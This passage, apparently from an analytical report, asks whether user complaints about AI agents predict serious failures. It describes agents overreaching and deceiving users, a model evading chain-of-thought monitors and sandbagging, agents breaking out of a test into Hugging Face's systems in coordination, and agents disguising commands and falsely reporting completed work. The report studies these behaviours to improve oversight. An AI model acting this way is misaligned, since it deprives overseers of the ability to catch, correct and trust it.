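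METR's scales for overreach and deception both have four levels, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. At the lowest level, the agent stays within its task. Higher up, it gets past routine security or monitoring, and at the top it resists people actively investigating it or trying to shut it down. Claude Opus 4.7 then placed each case within its level. It judged overreach by how hard the same actions would have been for a person, and deception by how hard it would have been to discover reliably.

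Twenty-five of the cases involved both. In five of the 44, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 if someone had applied it.

This is good news about the 44 cases and a strong argument for monitoring. It is much weaker evidence about agents in general, because a catalogue of failures that people noticed is unlikely to include undetectable ones. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

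The five cases that could have fooled a careful user are the most relevant to consumer reports. A monitor that reads every command might have caught them, but someone who reads only the agent's summary and glances at the result probably wouldn't notice them, and so wouldn't report them.

### Why fewer complaints can accompany more danger

Users can report only what they notice, so their reports are least informative about well-hidden failures. Suppose a developer replaces one model with another that makes half as many slips but conceals ten times as many failures. The figures are invented, and both models carry out the same number of tasks:

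| | Share that users report | Failures, old model | Reports, old model | Failures, new model | Reports, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 5,000 | 50 |
| Overreach | 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Concealed failures | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Total | | 11,100 | 110 | 7,000 | 60 |

Reports fall by 45%, and the new model is safer in the sense that users lose fewer files. But concealed failures become far more common, and they are not expected to produce even one report. Anyone who used the number of reports to measure danger would miss this increase and conclude that the new model was much safer.

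More reports of the usual kind wouldn't solve this. If ten times as many users complained about the slips and overreach they noticed, the total would fall from 1,100 to 600, but the concealed failures would still go unnoticed. Automated monitoring is better because it doesn't rely on users noticing anything. But it has a similar weakness if it relies on the model's written reasoning and the model becomes less likely to write down anything incriminating.

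### Fewer flags, less readable reasoning

GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many serious flags as Sol in OpenAI's simulation of coding work. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, reports that Astra was also harder to monitor. It could control its chain of thought better than Sol. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage.

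The two findings are hard to separate. If the monitor had caught 80% of Sol's serious failures but only 40% of Astra's, it would have flagged half as many for Astra even though both models failed equally often. No published evidence shows that detection fell this far in ordinary work, but we can't rule it out from the flags alone.

OpenAI is fairly optimistic. It stresses that Astra evaded monitors mostly when told to, and that in other tests Astra broke fewer safety and security restrictions than Sol. It found no sign of hidden messages within ordinary-looking reasoning, so it thinks evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It relies mainly on training models to behave well, with monitoring as an extra layer, which it has extended to all of Astra's tool use for customers. But it takes the trend seriously and wants ways to check models that don't depend on the chain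 of thought. On 9 September, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

Critics are more concerned about what the company can no longer see. The news site Transformer called it irresponsible to describe Astra as the world's most aligned model when the evidence was so questionable. It reported that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra could solve mathematical problems, including some that would take a human expert about half an hour, without writing any reasoning. If so, the tasks Astra can do with "little reasoning" may include most of what a consumer asks an agent to do.

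According to Transformer, Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said he was "deeply worried" by the trend because the company had no good substitute for monitoring the chain of thought. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, was "very worried" that Astra was deliberately doing badly on safety work it didn't like. Several kinds of misbehaviour had gone from common in Sol to almost absent in Astra, which suggested to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher, that OpenAI had covered up specific problems and left the underlying tendency in place.

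Greenblatt's objection is hard to test from outside, because a model that has learned to behave well and one that has learned what testers look for can both score zero. OpenAI says it built some of its tests after training, which is some evidence against the objection, but a model can recognise that it is being tested even if the test is new to it.

The optimistic reading of the fall in flags is quite persuasive for everyday damage, because monitors and users can notice deleted photos no matter what the model writes beforehand. But the fall is weak evidence either way about deliberate concealment.

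### Could users have foreseen the Hugging Face breach?

In July 2026, OpenAI models went beyond a test and reached Hugging Face's systems. That breach is a good case for checking whether consumer reports can warn of serious failures.

An internal research model drove most of the activity in the breach, with Sol in a lesser role. Users had no experience of the research model, which OpenAI (2026) said it had never intended to release. Sol was not released to the public until 9 July, so the complaints about deleted files appeared at about the same time as the breach.

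The models were also working in conditions very different from ordinary use, with reduced safeguards and extremely hard problems, some of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in a later test, the normal ChatGPT software and instructions could make such attacks more than 100 times rarer. Those protections are good for consumers, but they also remove much of the behaviour that consumers might otherwise have reported.

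Still, some of the causes resemble the eagerness to finish that OpenAI had already described in Sol's everyday overreach. OpenAI blames, among other things, a tendency to cheat on tasks and to persist when a task seems impossible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that in one training run, agents increasingly learned to exploit their surroundings when their proper tools were missing or broken, and that some received rewards for it. Someone who had studied reports of overreach might therefore have expected more capable models to break out of a test eventually, though the reports didn't indicate when or on what scale.

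Small cases had correctly shown that models would cheat, but they were a poor guide to how far the cheating could go. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra, one of the outside investigators, writes that she had expected to find a few agents acting separately, but more than a thousand had worked together. The typical published case from six months earlier was a single agent cheating on its own task.

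The useful warnings came from inside OpenAI. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the internet when they weren't supposed to have access. According to Axios, a security alert on 27 June led staff to more suspicious activity by agents, but they decided the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI now says it should have responded sooner to some of these early signals. These signals were close to Hale's falling objects, because they involved similar behaviour in the same systems and could easily have led to something worse. The precursor argument holds up fairly well for near misses inside a company, although precursors only help prevent serious failures if someone acts on them.

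OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face's systems. It had such monitors in July but wasn't running them on these tests. The estimate benefits from hindsight, since the company improved the monitors using what it learned from the breach.

The breach also weakens the reassurance from METR's catalogue. In about 7% of the transcripts Cotra's team examined, an agent disguised a command by making the record show a different one. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and the disguises were fairly obvious, but a person reading the same transcripts could have been misled too. Cotra doubts that the next warning will be so clear, because future agents could focus on deceiving human investigators instead.

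### Indicators worth testing

A raw count of complaints is a poor predictor, but developers could extract more specific information from the same reports and logs. Three indicators seem worth trying:

| Indicator | How to calculate it | What could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Severity mix | Share of failures that did serious damage or easily could have | Users stop reporting minor failures |
| Overreach after a prohibition | Violations ÷ tasks in which the user explicitly forbade something | The agent lost track of the instruction |
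| False accounts of completed work | Final messages that the log contradicts ÷ final messages checked | The agent misread a result, or faked the evidence as well |

Data from the mines give some support for using the severity mix. Yorio and Moore calculated the average number of working days lost or restricted per incident at each mine. Mines that averaged more than ten days had 1.64 times the odds of a death the next year compared with mines that averaged none, after allowing for hours worked. Mines that averaged one to three days did not clearly differ from those that averaged none. For agents, the severity score should include what could have happened, so that a wiped home directory counts as serious even if its owner had a backup.

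Counting only overreach that follows an explicit prohibition avoids most arguments about what the user meant. If someone asks an agent to tidy a computer, people can disagree about which folders the request covers. There was no such ambiguity when Replit's agent changed a database during a code freeze. A developer can also search its logs for tasks in which the user forbade something, then calculate the share in which the agent did it anyway.

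False accounts of completed work are the closest of the three to concealment. A developer can check for them without waiting for a complaint, by comparing the agent's final message with its log. For example, the agent may have written that all the tests passed when the log shows that it never ran them. The check also works on models whose chain of thought is unreliable, although it would miss an agent that had tampered with the log.

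Any of these indicators also needs an estimate of how many failures go undetected. A developer could plant harmless unauthorised changes in volunteers' accounts and count how many the volunteers report. If they report 20 of 100 changes, the real number of similar failures may be about five times the number of complaints, or more, since volunteers who expect a trick will be more alert than ordinary users. OpenAI's tests of whether Astra can evade its monitors do something similar for automated detection.

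To show that an indicator predicts serious incidents, researchers would have to run the kind of test on models that Yorio and Moore ran on mines. They would record the indicator for each model during its first month and later compare it with the model's rate of serious incidents per task. If the indicator works, models with worse scores should have higher rates, after allowing for how much access they had and how closely people watched them. The researchers should also publish their predictions in advance, because with so many possible indicators, at least one will seem to fit past incidents by chance.

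The main obstacle is that there are too few serious incidents to predict. The mining study had 668 mine-years with a death, whereas only a handful of companies make the leading models, and Axios names only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as having disclosed that their models got into real systems during tests. Researchers could instead try to predict how models behave when an independent body gives them wide access in demanding tests. If the indicator and the later tests ranked five models in exactly the same order, the probability of a chance match would be 1 in 120. With three models it would be 1 in 6, so a match would prove very little.

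An indicator would lose credibility if it stopped predicting anything once researchers adjusted for the number of tasks. It would then reflect how much a model is used rather than how dangerous it is, just as the number of minor injuries in a mine reflects the mine's size. It would be more worrying if the models with the fewest everyday failures did worst in tests of concealment. Developers would still have good reason to fix the faults that delete users' folders, but they could no longer treat a fall in complaints as evidence that a model was safe to trust with more.
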